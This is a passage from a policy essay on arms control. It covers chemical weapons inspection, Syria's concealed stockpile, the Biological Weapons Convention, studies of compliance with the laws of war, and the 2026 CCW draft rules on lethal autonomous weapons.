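| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol | Moderate | 49 |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, chloropicrin | Large-scale | 10 |
| Other chemical plants | Unlisted organic chemicals | Large-scale | 130 |

The 200 routine inspections took place in 39 countries. Most were at plants that make no listed chemical, because some of these plants could be converted to weapons production. Inspectors compare a plant's records and equipment with what the government declared. The American Chemical Society describes the visits as cooperative and reports that by June 2014 the OPCW had carried out more than 5,500 inspections of all kinds and visited over 2,000 of the more than 5,000 declared industrial sites.

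**Challenge inspections.** Routine inspections cover only declared sites, so the drafters added a procedure for other places. Any party may ask the OPCW to inspect any place on another party's territory, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council of 41 governments can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. Inspectors may land as little as 12 hours after the accused state learns of the request. Under the Convention's Verification Annex, that state may object to the requested perimeter and negotiate a different one, but it must let the inspectors in within 108 hours of their landing. It may conceal secrets unrelated to chemical weapons.

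No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect almost thirty years ago. The United States repeatedly accused Iran of breaches in the Convention's early years but never asked for one. A request is risky for the accuser because it may reveal what the accuser's spies know, and a team that finds nothing will seem to clear the accused. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have asked for one in April 2018 instead of launching airstrikes. OPCW investigators were already on their way to Syria to examine the attack at Douma, so a challenge inspection would have added little there. But it could have reached undeclared depots, where inspectors have since confirmed that Syria hid weapons.

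**Investigations of use.** At a party's request, OPCW experts can collect samples and interview witnesses to establish whether a chemical weapon was used. At first they had no standing mandate to name the user. In Syria, a joint OPCW-UN team identified users from 2015 until Russia vetoed its renewal in 2017. In June 2018 the OPCW's members voted to let its own staff identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria. Russia opposed this, but the OPCW can decide matters of substance by a two-thirds majority, so Russia could not block the decision as it could have in the CCW.

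### What the inspectors saw destroyed

The Convention's largest success is the destruction of declared stockpiles. The United States destroyed the last declared munition at a plant in Kentucky on 7 July 2023. The OPCW (2023) reports that its inspectors had by then verified the destruction of 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction*, Russia had declared roughly 40,000 tonnes and the United States nearly 30,000. Both missed the Convention's final deadline of 2012, Russia by five years and the United States by eleven.

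The main owners of chemical weapons joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and disarmed under inspection, while the main owners of mines and cluster munitions stayed out of the treaties banning those weapons. This is partly because the United States and the Soviet Union had already lost interest in gas. Soldiers with masks and protective suits can survive it, the wind can carry it back, and both powers had nuclear weapons. In 1990 they agreed to stop production and destroy most of their stocks. Inspection still mattered, because it meant neither had to trust the other's word that the shells were gone.

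The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 member states, and only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan have not joined. South Korea's defence ministry believes that North Korea holds several thousand tonnes of chemical weapons, but the OPCW has no power to inspect them.

### Syria: a party that cheated

Syria joined the Convention in September 2013, a few weeks after a sarin attack on the Damascus suburb of Ghouta killed an estimated 1,400 people and the United States threatened to bomb the country. Within a year, foreign ships had removed 1,308 tonnes of its chemical agents for destruction, according to the Arms Control Association's *Syria Pursues Plan to Complete CW Elimination*. The OPCW later verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria had declared.

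Bashar al-Assad's government kept part of its arsenal and continued to use it. In 2020 the OPCW's investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that Syria's air force had dropped sarin and chlorine on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. This was the first time the OPCW's staff had formally accused a member of using chemical weapons, according to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*. The Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and the sites used for those attacks. Syria did neither, and in April 2021 the members suspended its voting rights. The investigators published their fifth report, on Kafr Zeita, in January 2026.

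Inspectors had doubted Syria's declaration since 2014. They listed 26 gaps and contradictions in it and had resolved only seven by May 2026, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). They could not settle the rest while Assad's officials controlled the sites, files and witnesses.

After Assad fell in December 2024, Syria's new government opened the files on the chemical weapons programme. By June 2026 it had arranged 32 visits by inspectors and handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents, its ambassador told the UN Security Council (UN News, *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria*, 2026). In May 2026 inspectors found dozens of undeclared aerial bombs and rockets. Some of the rockets were of the type that hit Ghouta, and *Hidden chemical weapons sites emerge in Syria amid fragile security transition* (Sampson, 2026) adds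 that the bombs were of the same kind as those dropped on Ltamenah. The OPCW now believes that more than 100 sites, besides the 26 that Syria declared, may have been part of the programme.

Even a cooperative government cannot easily give a complete account of its chemical weapons. In January 2026 inspectors went to a base near Aleppo to examine 75 undeclared cylinders, which they had asked the authorities to leave in place. The cylinders were gone. Officials said they had been removed on 24 December and reportedly destroyed at a scrapyard. Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, told Flatoff (2026), in *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*, that he did not expect the country's declaration ever to be completely accurate. Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026) reports that OPCW members restored those rights in July 2026. Al-Monitor's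 *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) reports that by September Syria had destroyed 42 aerial bombs, the first such work since 2014.

A determined government hid weapons for eleven years and killed people with them, so critics can fairly call this a failure of inspection. But inspectors did not give false assurance. They never certified the declaration as complete, and they explained why to other governments every month. They also named the units that carried out attacks and removed most of the arsenal. Without the 1,308 tonnes that left the country in 2014, Assad had to rely more on chlorine, which is much less deadly than sarin.

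### Novichok and other poisons

In March 2018 someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury with a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists developed. Both survived. Dawn Sturgess, a local woman with no connection to the Skripals, died that July after handling a discarded perfume bottle that contained the agent. OPCW laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the poison, but the OPCW had no mandate to name the poisoner. Britain accused Russia, and repeated the accusation in its *Statement to the 109th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* on the seventh anniversary of Sturgess's death. Russia denies responsibility.

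Russia had finished destroying its declared stocks only six months before the attack, and it had never declared any Novichok agents. An assassin needs a few grams at most, which is far less than routine inspection could find and no more than a research laboratory may lawfully hold. The quantity part of the general purpose criterion therefore does not help against murder on this scale.

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, even one its schedules don't list. No schedule listed Novichok agents when the Skripals were poisoned with one in 2018, but the poisoning still broke the Convention. Member states added several Novichok agents to Schedule 1 in 2019. The next year, OPCW laboratories tested samples from the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny and found a nerve agent related to the listed ones but not on the list.

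Navalny died in a Russian prison in February 2024. Two years later Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden announced that he had been killed with epibatidine, a toxin that occurs naturally in a South American frog and is more poisonous than the nerve agent VX. Epibatidine is not listed in the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules. The OPCW's director-general replied that any chemical used to kill or harm people through its toxic properties is a chemical weapon, whether natural or synthetic. He left it to the member states to deal with the five governments' accusation.

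### Tear gas in Ukraine

OPCW experts have visited Ukraine three times at its request and found CS, a common tear gas, in samples from several places on the battlefield. In trench warfare, soldiers can use CS as part of a lethal attack by driving the enemy out of a dugout and into the open, much as American troops used white phosphorus in Fallujah. Soldiers who see a cloud coming also cannot tell whether it is CS or a deadlier chemical, and may retaliate with a deadlier one.

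The OPCW did not say who had used the gas, because its members have authorised it to name users only in Syria. Canada told the OPCW in October 2025 that Germany and the Netherlands held Russian forces responsible for many attacks with tear gas and chloropicrin. Chloropicrin is a First World War choking agent that farmers now use to fumigate soil. OPCW inspectors have not confirmed its use in Ukraine.

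In November 2026 the OPCW published a report by Ukrainian investigators that blames Russian troops for a tear gas attack in 2024. Vivdych (2026) writes in *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack* that the OPCW found that Ukraine's handling of the evidence met its standards. Russia's envoy replied that the report relied on a fabricated post from a defunct Telegram channel. Russia accuses Ukraine of using toxic chemicals too, and in July 2025 it asked the OPCW for a technical visit of its own. According to Dunya News' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use* (2026), 34 countries and the European Union called on Russia to stop its alleged use of toxic chemicals.

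Ukraine's report has less authority than an OPCW finding would, because Ukraine is a party to the war. But Ukraine had no better option, since the OPCW's members have not voted to extend the Syrian mandate to other countries. The director-general told them in March 2026 that his staff cannot act on their own initiative in Sudan either, where there are allegations of chemical attacks.

The inspectorate also lacked a quarter of its €83 million budget for 2026, mainly because the United States had not paid in full, and it planned to pause operations in December (Deutsch 2026, *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*). The pause may halt the destruction of munitions in Syria. Koblentz (2026), in *Chemical Security Is National Security*, reports that the United States has stopped funding work to find and destroy chemical weapons more generally.

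### The Biological Weapons Convention

The general purpose criterion first appeared in the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. The convention bars its parties from developing, producing or stockpiling germs or toxins of types and in quantities that have no justification for protective or other peaceful purposes, and from making weapons to deliver them.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A party that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States, all permanent members, led the negotiations. President Nixon had ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, on advice that such weapons were slow and unpredictable and added little to nuclear ones, so his government did not insist on inspection.

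Soon after signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet Union expanded its own programme behind a civilian organisation called Biopreparat, which posed as a maker of medicines and vaccines. Tens of thousands of people worked on anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed more than sixty people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. The United States suspected the truth at once but had no way to send inspectors. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain and described the programme. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992. Russia later let British and American teams visit some civilian sites but never the main military ones.

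From 1995 a negotiating group in Geneva drafted a verification protocol for the treaty, with yearly declarations, visits to declared laboratories and investigations of suspected breaches. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, and the talks collapsed. Its delegate argued that the protocol would not catch cheats and would expose biodefence work and companies' trade secrets.

The American objection had some force. A vial of germs can be grown into enough for a weapon within weeks, in the same fermenters that produce vaccines, and the owner can sterilise the equipment before an inspection. A chemical arsenal, by contrast, takes tonnes of material and large plants. But the Soviet biological programme had production halls, test ranges and a huge workforce, and inspectors with the right to visit suspicious sites would have had a good chance of noticing something. The protocol might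 have missed a small programme and still made a large one very difficult to hide.

The Biological Weapons Convention has nearly 190 parties and a support unit with a handful of staff, and many parties do not file their yearly reports. No party is confirmed to have used germ weapons in war since the treaty entered into force in 1975. The chemical treaty has a worse record on use, but the difference is weak evidence about the value of inspection, because governments have found gas more useful than disease on the battlefield and nobody has looked for hidden germ weapons as the OPCW looked for chemical weapons in Syria.

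### How much carries over to software

A definition by purpose would suit military AI better than a list of banned programs. The same image-recognition program can find earthquake survivors, steer a tractor or pick out soldiers for a drone to attack. A ban on named programs would either outlaw the civilian uses or leave the military one legal, and programmers could get round it faster than chemists can design a new poison. A rule covering any software intended for a prohibited use would also apply to techniques not yet invented.

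However, the chemical definition works partly because outsiders can check quantities. A state with a hundred tonnes of sarin cannot credibly claim to hold it for medical research. Software allows no comparable check, because one copy of a targeting program does the same work as ten thousand, and extra copies cost almost nothing to make. The type of program would still give outsiders some evidence, since one trained only to recognise one army's tanks has few civilian uses. For general-purpose models, they would have little evidence beyond the owner's stated purpose.

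A ban on AI weapons would also have to draw the line between permitted and forbidden uses in a different place. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids almost every hostile use of poison, so an inspector who finds nerve agent in an artillery shell doesn't need to know how the gunners planned to use it. Most governments would let armies keep AI for navigation, logistics and missile defence, and many would allow some autonomous attacks. The same army would then have both permitted and forbidden uses of AI, possibly on the same drone with different settings.

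Industrial inspection depends on physical evidence. Making nerve agent requires particular ingredients, which companies buy and sell, and plants that can handle them, and the agent leaves traces. In August 2025 inspectors in Syria took samples from decayed, buried barrels, and laboratories still found a chemical warfare agent in them. A programmer can write targeting software in an ordinary office and leave nothing to sample. After a strike, the wreckage may show which company built the drone but not whether a pilot or a program chose the target. Inspectors could count an army's drones, warheads and perhaps specialised chips, but that would not tell them how much the weapons did without people.

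Wan, Tefera and colleagues, in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, compare autonomous weapons with biological agents instead. Developers can use civilian equipment for both, and a model built for logistics can be adapted for targeting. Wan and colleagues fear that military AI will also end up with signed treaties and voluntary reports but no verification. They add that the major powers that blocked the 2001 protocol are now resisting binding rules on autonomous weapons. This is true of the United States, which rejected the protocol, but less clearly of the others. The comparison is good on verification but too hopeful about compliance, because Nixon gave up germ weapons when his advisers saw little use for them, whereas the leading armies expect a great deal from autonomous ones.

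Investigating attacks after they happen may be the part of the chemical weapons model that transfers best to military AI. OPCW investigators identified the helicopter unit at Kafr Zeita by comparing many kinds of evidence, including official documents from the new Syrian government. An investigator of an unlawful AI strike would need the weapon's logs, the orders and the crew's testimony, most of which the attacker would control. A treaty could require armies to keep such records and hand them over on request. Somebody would also have to authorise the investigators, and under the CCW's consensus rule any party, including the accused, could block this.

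## Compliance across many wars and treaties

Submarines, mines and gas each have peculiarities that make it risky to draw general lessons from any one of them. Several political scientists have therefore compared many wars or treaties at once. This loses detail about each case but can show patterns that no single case reveals.

### Which rules armies broke most

James Morrow, of the University of Michigan, measured how well states kept the laws of war in the twentieth century. He published the main results in *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007) and described the data more fully in *The Laws of War as an International Institution* (2009), a set of draft book chapters. He and his colleague Hyeran Jo covered the wars between states from the Boxer Rebellion of 1900 to the Gulf War of 1991. They scored how each state treated each of its enemies in several areas of law, so France's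 treatment of German prisoners in the First World War is one case. The scores combine how serious the violations were and how often they happened, based mostly on historians' accounts.

Of the 947 cases with evidence, 41% show no violations and 32% show only minor or infrequent ones. In 21%, the violations were worse but the rule still had some effect, and in 6% the state largely ignored the rule. The table ranks eight areas from the best compliance record to the worst, using statistical estimates that allow for other differences between the cases, such as how bloody the war was.

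| Area of law | Who can usually break the rule | Pairs of enemies in which neither side broke it |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Only troops whose commanders issue the weapons | 79 of 102 |
| Armistices and ceasefires | Local commanders | 13 of 34 |
| Conduct at sea | Ship captains | 12 of 50 |
| Aerial bombing | Pilots and their commanders | 20 of 80 |
| Cultural property | Any soldier | 1 of 33 |
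| Treatment of the wounded | Any soldier | 2 of 59 |
| Prisoners of war | Any soldier | 6 of 85 |
| Treatment of civilians | Any soldier | 2 of 90 |

Only the top row concerns a weapons ban, and for most of the period that ban covered only the weapons' use. Compliance with it was far better than with the seven sets of conduct rules below it. Morrow attributes the order to how many people are in a position to break each rule. Soldiers cannot fire gas shells unless their commanders supply them, but anyone with a rifle can kill a prisoner or rob a family. By this reasoning, a rule on autonomous weapons would be easier to keep if only senior commanders could switch on the forbidden functions, and harder if any drone crew could.

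The score for gas probably overstates compliance. Morrow and Jo left states without aircraft out of the bombing figures because those states could not have broken the rule, but they counted states without gas as complying, on the assumption that any state could have made some. They also treated a lack of reports as evidence that a state had not used gas, though researchers have investigated gas use unusually thoroughly. In nine pairs of enemies, both sides broke the ban, and their average record is worse than that of pairs in which both sides broke the rules in any other area.

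Conduct at sea ranks surprisingly high for compliance, given that it includes the submarine rule. One reason is that the data do not weight wars by size. They count Germany and the Western Allies in the Second World War as one pair, the same as two small navies that exchanged fire once. The data also exclude civil wars and end before the Chemical Weapons Convention and the mine ban took effect, so they cannot show how well modern bans on possession work.

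### Retaliation as enforcement

Two states at war may obey the law even though no police force can compel them to, because each expects the other to answer a violation in kind. Political scientists call this reciprocity. Morrow found that both sides were at the same level of compliance in more than half the comparisons, and no more than one level apart on his four-level scale in over 90%.

States also matched each other's violations quickly. Morrow estimates that a state had about a 15% chance of breaking a given rule in the first month of a war if its enemy had not done so. Once the enemy had broken the rule, the chance that the state would also break it within five days was about five in six. This does not prove retaliation, since the second state may have planned the violation anyway. And when both sides obey, the data cannot show whether they feared retaliation or had no wish to break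 the rule.

Reciprocity works badly when states cannot tell whether a violation was ordered. If enemy troops shoot surrendering soldiers, the victims' general may not know whether the enemy command ordered it or a frightened platoon acted alone. Retaliating could start a spiral of reprisals that neither government wants, but doing nothing could encourage more killings. Gas attacks cause less confusion because a barrage of gas shells implies an order.

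Retaliation also has to hurt the violator to deter it, and Ethiopia had too few aircraft to answer Italian bombing in 1935. Morrow examined seventeen serious first violations that came earlier than his estimates predicted, and judged that at least eleven favoured the violator even if the victim replied in kind. The law professor Eric Posner, summarising Morrow's later book in *James Morrow, Order Within Anarchy*, adds that a state may break a rule because the rule disadvantages the enemy so much that nobody can expect the enemy to keep it.

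The risk of a first violation was highest in the opening days of a war and fell by more than half within a month. Morrow's explanation is that a state that gains from breaking a rule has no reason to wait. He found only nine serious first violations after more than a year of fighting. This timing is evidence against the common belief that states break the rules when they are losing and desperate. Iraq's use of gas against Iran in 1983 comes closest to fitting that belief, but even Iraq was not near defeat.

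This pattern favours bans on possession, because an army cannot use a weapon on the first day of a war if it does not have it. But such a ban also leaves a state that complies unable to retaliate in kind. Morrow found little sign that states answer a violation in one area with a violation in another, such as mistreating prisoners in response to gas attacks, though he calls the evidence weak. A state that has destroyed its own stocks must therefore rely on inspectors, allies or other weapons to deter cheating. Governments that fear a neighbour outside the treaty may not find that enough, as the withdrawals from the mine ban suggest.

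### Whether joining a treaty changes conduct

A simple count shows almost no benefit from treaties. States fully complied in 42% of cases when both enemies had ratified the relevant treaty and in 39% when they had not. Morrow finds an effect only after allowing for the area of law and the enemy's behaviour. When both sides had ratified, each responded more strongly to the other's violations, by about 25% to 160% depending on the comparison. He thinks this made violations less attractive to begin with.

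Democracies that had ratified a treaty complied more than those that had not, which had the worst record of any group. About a third of this gap comes from aerial bombing, which no treaty specifically regulated and which democracies carried out on the largest scale. Ratification did not change how non-democratic governments behaved, except by strengthening retaliation when both sides had ratified. Compliance was worst when only one side had ratified. This supports the view that a treaty's value in war depends on which states stay out.

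Valentino, Huth and Croco (2006), in *Covenants Without the Sword*, reached a bleaker conclusion. They counted the civilians states deliberately killed in wars between 1900 and 2003, and found no evidence that parties to the Hague or Geneva Conventions killed fewer. This was also true of democracies, and of wars in which both sides had joined the treaties. The finding held when they excluded the two world wars and when they excluded cases of occupation.

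Instead, they found that military incentives mattered. States killed significantly more civilians in wars of attrition, campaigns against guerrillas, long wars and wars for expansive aims. In these wars, governments are more likely to believe that killing civilians will force an early surrender or damage the enemy's war production. The political scientist Alexander Downes obtained somewhat different results from his own data, which recorded whether a state had targeted civilians but not how many it killed.

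The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The effect Morrow found depends mainly on retaliation, and civilians, whose treatment has the worst compliance record in his table, usually cannot retaliate. Valentino and colleagues studied only deliberate killing, so their result is weak evidence about compliance with the duties to take precautions and avoid excessive incidental harm. Those are the targeting rules that AI software is most likely to affect. Most of the wars they studied also took place before Additional Protocol I set out those duties in 1977.

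German treatment of prisoners in the Second World War shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of a treaty. Adam Chilton, reviewing Morrow's book in *Gaming the Laws of War*, notes that Germany had ratified the treaties on prisoners but treated prisoners taken on the western and eastern fronts very differently. The Soviet Union had not joined the 1929 convention on prisoners, so the contrast fits Morrow's finding about joint ratification. But Nazi leaders also saw the eastern campaign as a racial war, and they would probably have let Soviet prisoners starve even if the Soviet Union had joined.

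### Three rules in one war

Jeffrey Legro, another political scientist, avoided some of these problems by comparing three restrictions within a single war. In *Which Norms Matter?* (1997), he asked why the powers in the Second World War abandoned the submarine rule and went on to bomb cities, but did not use gas against one another in Europe. The legal texts do not explain the difference, because the submarine rule was clear and widely accepted.

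Legro's answer was military culture, the settled beliefs of each armed service about how to fight. German submariners saw attacks on merchant shipping as their main task, while the British navy was built around battleships and expected submarines to attack warships. The Royal Air Force believed that bombing the enemy's homeland could win a war. Some airmen of the period defended the threat to cities on moral grounds, arguing that it would prevent wars or end them quickly. Army officers in several countries thought gas slowed an offensive and was poorly suited to their way of fighting.

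Geography, as well as culture, explains part of this. Britain lived on imports by sea and Germany did not, so Germany had much more to gain from attacking merchant ships. The American navy also doesn't fit Legro's argument well, since it dropped the submarine rule in a day. Still, the argument usefully shows that a weapon's military value is partly a matter of opinion. If officers have not yet built their plans around a weapon, they give up less by following a rule against it.

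### Agreements without inspectors

Few rules have had independent inspectors. Wan and colleagues sorted 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 by how the parties check one another. Nearly 40% provide for no oversight. Others let parties raise concerns, or require reports that nobody verifies. States concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. One of those two, the New START treaty on American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

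The analysis came out of a two-day research event, and it gives a minor regional agreement the same weight as a major nuclear treaty. One heading gives 40% as the share of regulated weapons that lack oversight, but the figure is actually the share of agreements. The figure measures how treaties are written, not whether states obey them. The blinding laser protocol has no inspectors and no known violation, while Syria cheated under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has the most elaborate inspection system of any weapons ban.

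Wan and colleagues attribute the success of the 1990s to trust between rivals who were vulnerable to each other. Distrust explains it at least as well, because a government that trusted its rival would not need to count the rival's missiles. The end of the Cold War also left both sides with large arsenals they no longer wanted, which made inspection easier to accept.

### The selection problem

Governments tend to ban weapons they can do without, so good compliance with a ban may show only that the weapon was not very useful. In "Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?" (1996), the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that states often keep agreements because the agreements require little that they would not have done anyway.

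The 1899 ban on expanding bullets, which widen on impact and cause terrible wounds, is an early example. Lena Trabucco writes in the collection by Boyd and colleagues that many colonial powers argued the ban applied only to wars among European nations. They gave up the bullets against enemies who could use them too, but claimed the right to keep using them on colonised peoples.

*Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War* (Watts, 2015) surveys centuries of attempts to restrict weapons and identifies six weapon traits that seem to affect whether those attempts succeed.

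| Trait | Easier to regulate | Harder to regulate |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Offers little advantage, like gas against prepared troops | Reaches protected enemies or wins wars, like nuclear weapons |
| Novelty | Often an unfamiliar kind of weapon, though the record is mixed | Usually an improvement on a familiar type |
| Deployment | Not yet in service, like blinding lasers in 1995 | Already in many arsenals, like mines |
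| Medical compatibility | Causes wounds that defeat normal treatment, like fragments X-rays cannot detect | Causes wounds that field hospitals know how to treat |
| Disruptiveness | Leaves the military balance much as it was | Threatens established powers, like the crossbow or submarine |
| Notoriety | Provokes public revulsion, like poison | Attracts little public attention |

Watts considers effectiveness probably the most important trait. He suggests that the bans on undetectable fragments and on chemical and biological weapons may owe as much to the weapons' limited usefulness as to the suffering they cause. Disruptiveness is another trait, and restrictions on disruptive weapons can hide self-interest behind humanitarian language. A medieval church council condemned the crossbow, and Watts thinks the real aim was to protect mounted nobles from men who could shoot them off their horses.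 The ban had no lasting effect.

Watts admits that the traits can conflict and that politics may outweigh all of them. The traits are also easier to apply in hindsight. A banned weapon attracts less research and training, so it may look ineffective partly because states banned it. But Watts also notes that states that refuse to give up a widely deployed weapon will sometimes accept limits on how they use it, which bears directly on the choice between the two legal models.

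A direct comparison of compliance is biased against conduct rules, because states tend to use them for weapons that are hard to restrict. Submarines came under a conduct rule because most naval powers had refused to abolish them. If the same powers had accepted a conduct rule for blinding lasers, they might have kept it as well as they have kept the ban.

### How much of the effect is left

One reply is that it is useful for treaties to select the states that were already willing to comply. In Morrow's theory, joining a treaty shows an enemy what to expect, and governments that intend to break a rule have a reason not to join. His data give this some support, since non-democracies that attached reservations to a treaty later violated it somewhat more than those that did not. A government that learns before a war which neighbours refuse a rule can prepare for them, even if the rule has not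 changed any state's intentions.

Other researchers have tried to separate the two effects statistically. In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005), Jana von Stein re-examined a finding that states kept a promise to the International Monetary Fund not to restrict certain payments. She attributed much of the apparent effect to which states chose to make the promise. Beth Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied that an effect remained when they compared states that had been similar before some of them made it. The weapons bans provide too few cases for such a test, and an agreement about payments is weak evidence about conduct in war.

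The history of mines is better evidence that a ban can restrain states that want the weapon. Watts cites it as proof that a weapon's notoriety can outweigh its effectiveness and wide deployment. The five recent withdrawals from the mine ban are also evidence of restraint, since those states would have had no reason to leave if membership had no drawbacks for them. But the ban restrained them only until they thought the drawbacks had become too great.

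States also sometimes accept rules they do not want. In *Social Pressure and the Making of Wartime Civilian Protection Rules*, Giovanni Mantilla uses records from several archives to explain how the main rules protecting civilians entered treaty law in the 1970s. He attributes the outcome to pressure from Third World and socialist states and to other governments' efforts to save face. This is a good reply to the claim that the law contains only what powerful states found convenient. It is weaker evidence about compliance, since the United States took part in the negotiations but never ratified the result.

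In *Autonomous weapons* (2016), Watts applied his six traits to these weapons and found that only some favoured regulation. He concluded that resistance would prevail for now, especially because states did not know how effective the weapons would be. Armies have since gained much experience with armed drones and AI targeting. If that experience persuades them that autonomy wins battles, his theory predicts even more resistance to a ban, though they might still accept rules on use.

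## Autonomous weapons: the rules states drafted in 2024–2026

Under Watts's theory, armies may refuse to give up autonomous weapons but accept some limits on their use. The text the CCW's expert group finished in September 2026 comes close to this outcome, but it is not yet law anywhere.

In 2023 the CCW's parties asked the expert group, officially the GGE on LAWS, to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Governments would agree on the content of a possible treaty before deciding whether to have one. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, combined their proposals in a "rolling text" and revised it over two and a half years. The delegates adopted the last version by consensus on 4 September 2026 as part of their report, which UNODA (2026) lists as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

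### What the group kept and deleted

GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the draft of 18 December 2025, shows what delegates had provisionally agreed nine months earlier. The table groups the draft's main provisions by type and compares them with the later text.

| Provision in the December 2025 draft | Kind of rule | By 4 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No use of autonomous weapons that inherently cause unnecessary suffering, are inherently indiscriminate or cannot otherwise comply with IHL | Worded as a ban, but restates existing law | Kept |
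| No use if the user cannot anticipate and limit the effects as IHL requires | Conduct rule, restates existing law | Kept |
| No making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring of weapons that nobody can use lawfully | Weapons ban | Deleted |
| "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" over use and effects | Conduct rule; states dispute whether it is new | Kept, with changes |
| Use only inside a defined perimeter and against "military objects" | Conduct rule, stricter than existing law | No limit to military objectives by nature |
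| No significant change to the mission by the system itself without human intervention | Conduct rule, new | Kept, with changes |
| Legal reviews before and after fielding | Restates Article 36 | Kept, but each state follows its own obligations |
| Individual accountability and investigation of incidents | Mostly restates existing law | Kept, with less detail |

The December draft contained only one weapons ban like those in the mine and chemical weapons treaties. States were to refrain from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that could not comply with IHL. They could keep a minimum quantity for training and for developing countermeasures, much as parties to the mine ban may keep a few mines.

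In den Bosch deleted this paragraph on 3 September, a day before the deadline. According to the transcript (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026), he explained that some delegations rejected the word "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, and that "should" might weaken obligations states already had. He suggested negotiators could return to the subject later. Austria, Brazil and the Philippines said they regretted the deletion but did not block the text. Like the Geneva Protocol of 1925, the remaining prohibitions cover only use.

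These prohibitions also add little, because using a weapon that nobody can use in compliance with IHL was already unlawful, as the UN General Assembly had reaffirmed in resolution 80/57. The draft text does not name any type of weapon that belongs in this category, so each government decides through its own legal review, and no government has much reason to put its own weapon there. Switzerland told the meeting that the 3 September draft kept the logic of the two-tier approach, which is true of its structure, but no weapon is known to belong to the first tier.

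The conduct rules have more content. The December draft told commanders to limit how long a weapon may search for targets and how many attacks it may make on its own, which the targeting rules do not expressly require. It also listed ways for people to keep control, such as a means of deactivating the weapon in time and safeguards against software that changes its own mission as it learns. Most of these provisions used "should", so a government could reject one without admitting that it had broken the law.

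The draft lost some of its strongest protections in the last days. *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (Yu, 2026) summarises a report, based on anonymous sources, that American and Russian diplomats rewrote parts of the text in the final 15 hours and removed a requirement that weapons operate in a "predictable and reliable" way. The transcripts are consistent with this account. Armenia welcomed the draft's reliability safeguards on 3 September, and a week later Austria complained that a few delegations had brought "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute.

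The adopted text also does not limit autonomous attacks to objects that are military objectives by nature, as the ICRC had sought. Under Additional Protocol I, an object can become a military objective through its nature, location, purpose or use. A tank or a missile launcher is one by nature, and a sensor can often recognise it by its shape or heat. A farmhouse becomes one only when soldiers use it, and it may stop being one an hour later. The ICRC's limit would therefore have ruled out the targets that software is most likely to misjudge. It would also have barred autonomous attacks on civilian lorries carrying ammunition, which armies may lawfully attack and often want to.

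### The definition

Under paragraph 25 of the report, a lethal autonomous weapon system consists of at least one weapon and technological components "operating together". The combination "is capable of" finding, choosing and attacking a target without a human operator stepping in, and of doing so "in a way that results in loss of life". *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk! by the legal scholar Aurel Sari, reproduces the final wording.

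The reference to loss of life resulted from a long dispute. South Korea and others wanted the definition to mention lethal force because the group's mandate concerned "lethal" systems. Panama objected that IHL protects civilians from injury as well as death and has no separate category of lethal weapons. Several delegations feared that a maker could escape the rules by saying a weapon was designed to destroy equipment. A subparagraph in the December draft had addressed this by keeping a system within the definition even when a particular use only injured people or damaged objects.

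The final text includes both the phrase and the subparagraph. Just before the last meeting, In den Bosch stated for the record how to read them together, according to a United Nations transcript of 4 September. He said that the words "is capable of" apply to everything that follows them, including the manner of engagement. The definition does not depend on the system's design purpose or primary function, and he noted that the group had considered proposals in those terms and had not adopted them. On this reading, a drone that could kill a tank crew is still a lethal autonomous weapon when it attacks an empty tank.

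A design test would have let governments decide what the rules covered by how they described their own weapons, as they can with smoke shells under the incendiary weapons protocol. Ireland called the proposal to add "designed to" another loophole. The argument against a capability test is that almost any weapon can kill, so the test covers systems that nobody regards as killer robots.

### Air defence as a test case

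Air defence shows the difference best because armed forces have relied on partly autonomous systems there for decades. An incoming missile may leave a ship's crew only seconds to react, so some guns can detect, track and fire on their own while the crew watches. By 2015, at least 30 countries had defensive systems with such a mode. In the Dutch government's briefing for diplomats, *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, the chair described a dispute over whether existing defensive systems should count as autonomous weapons.

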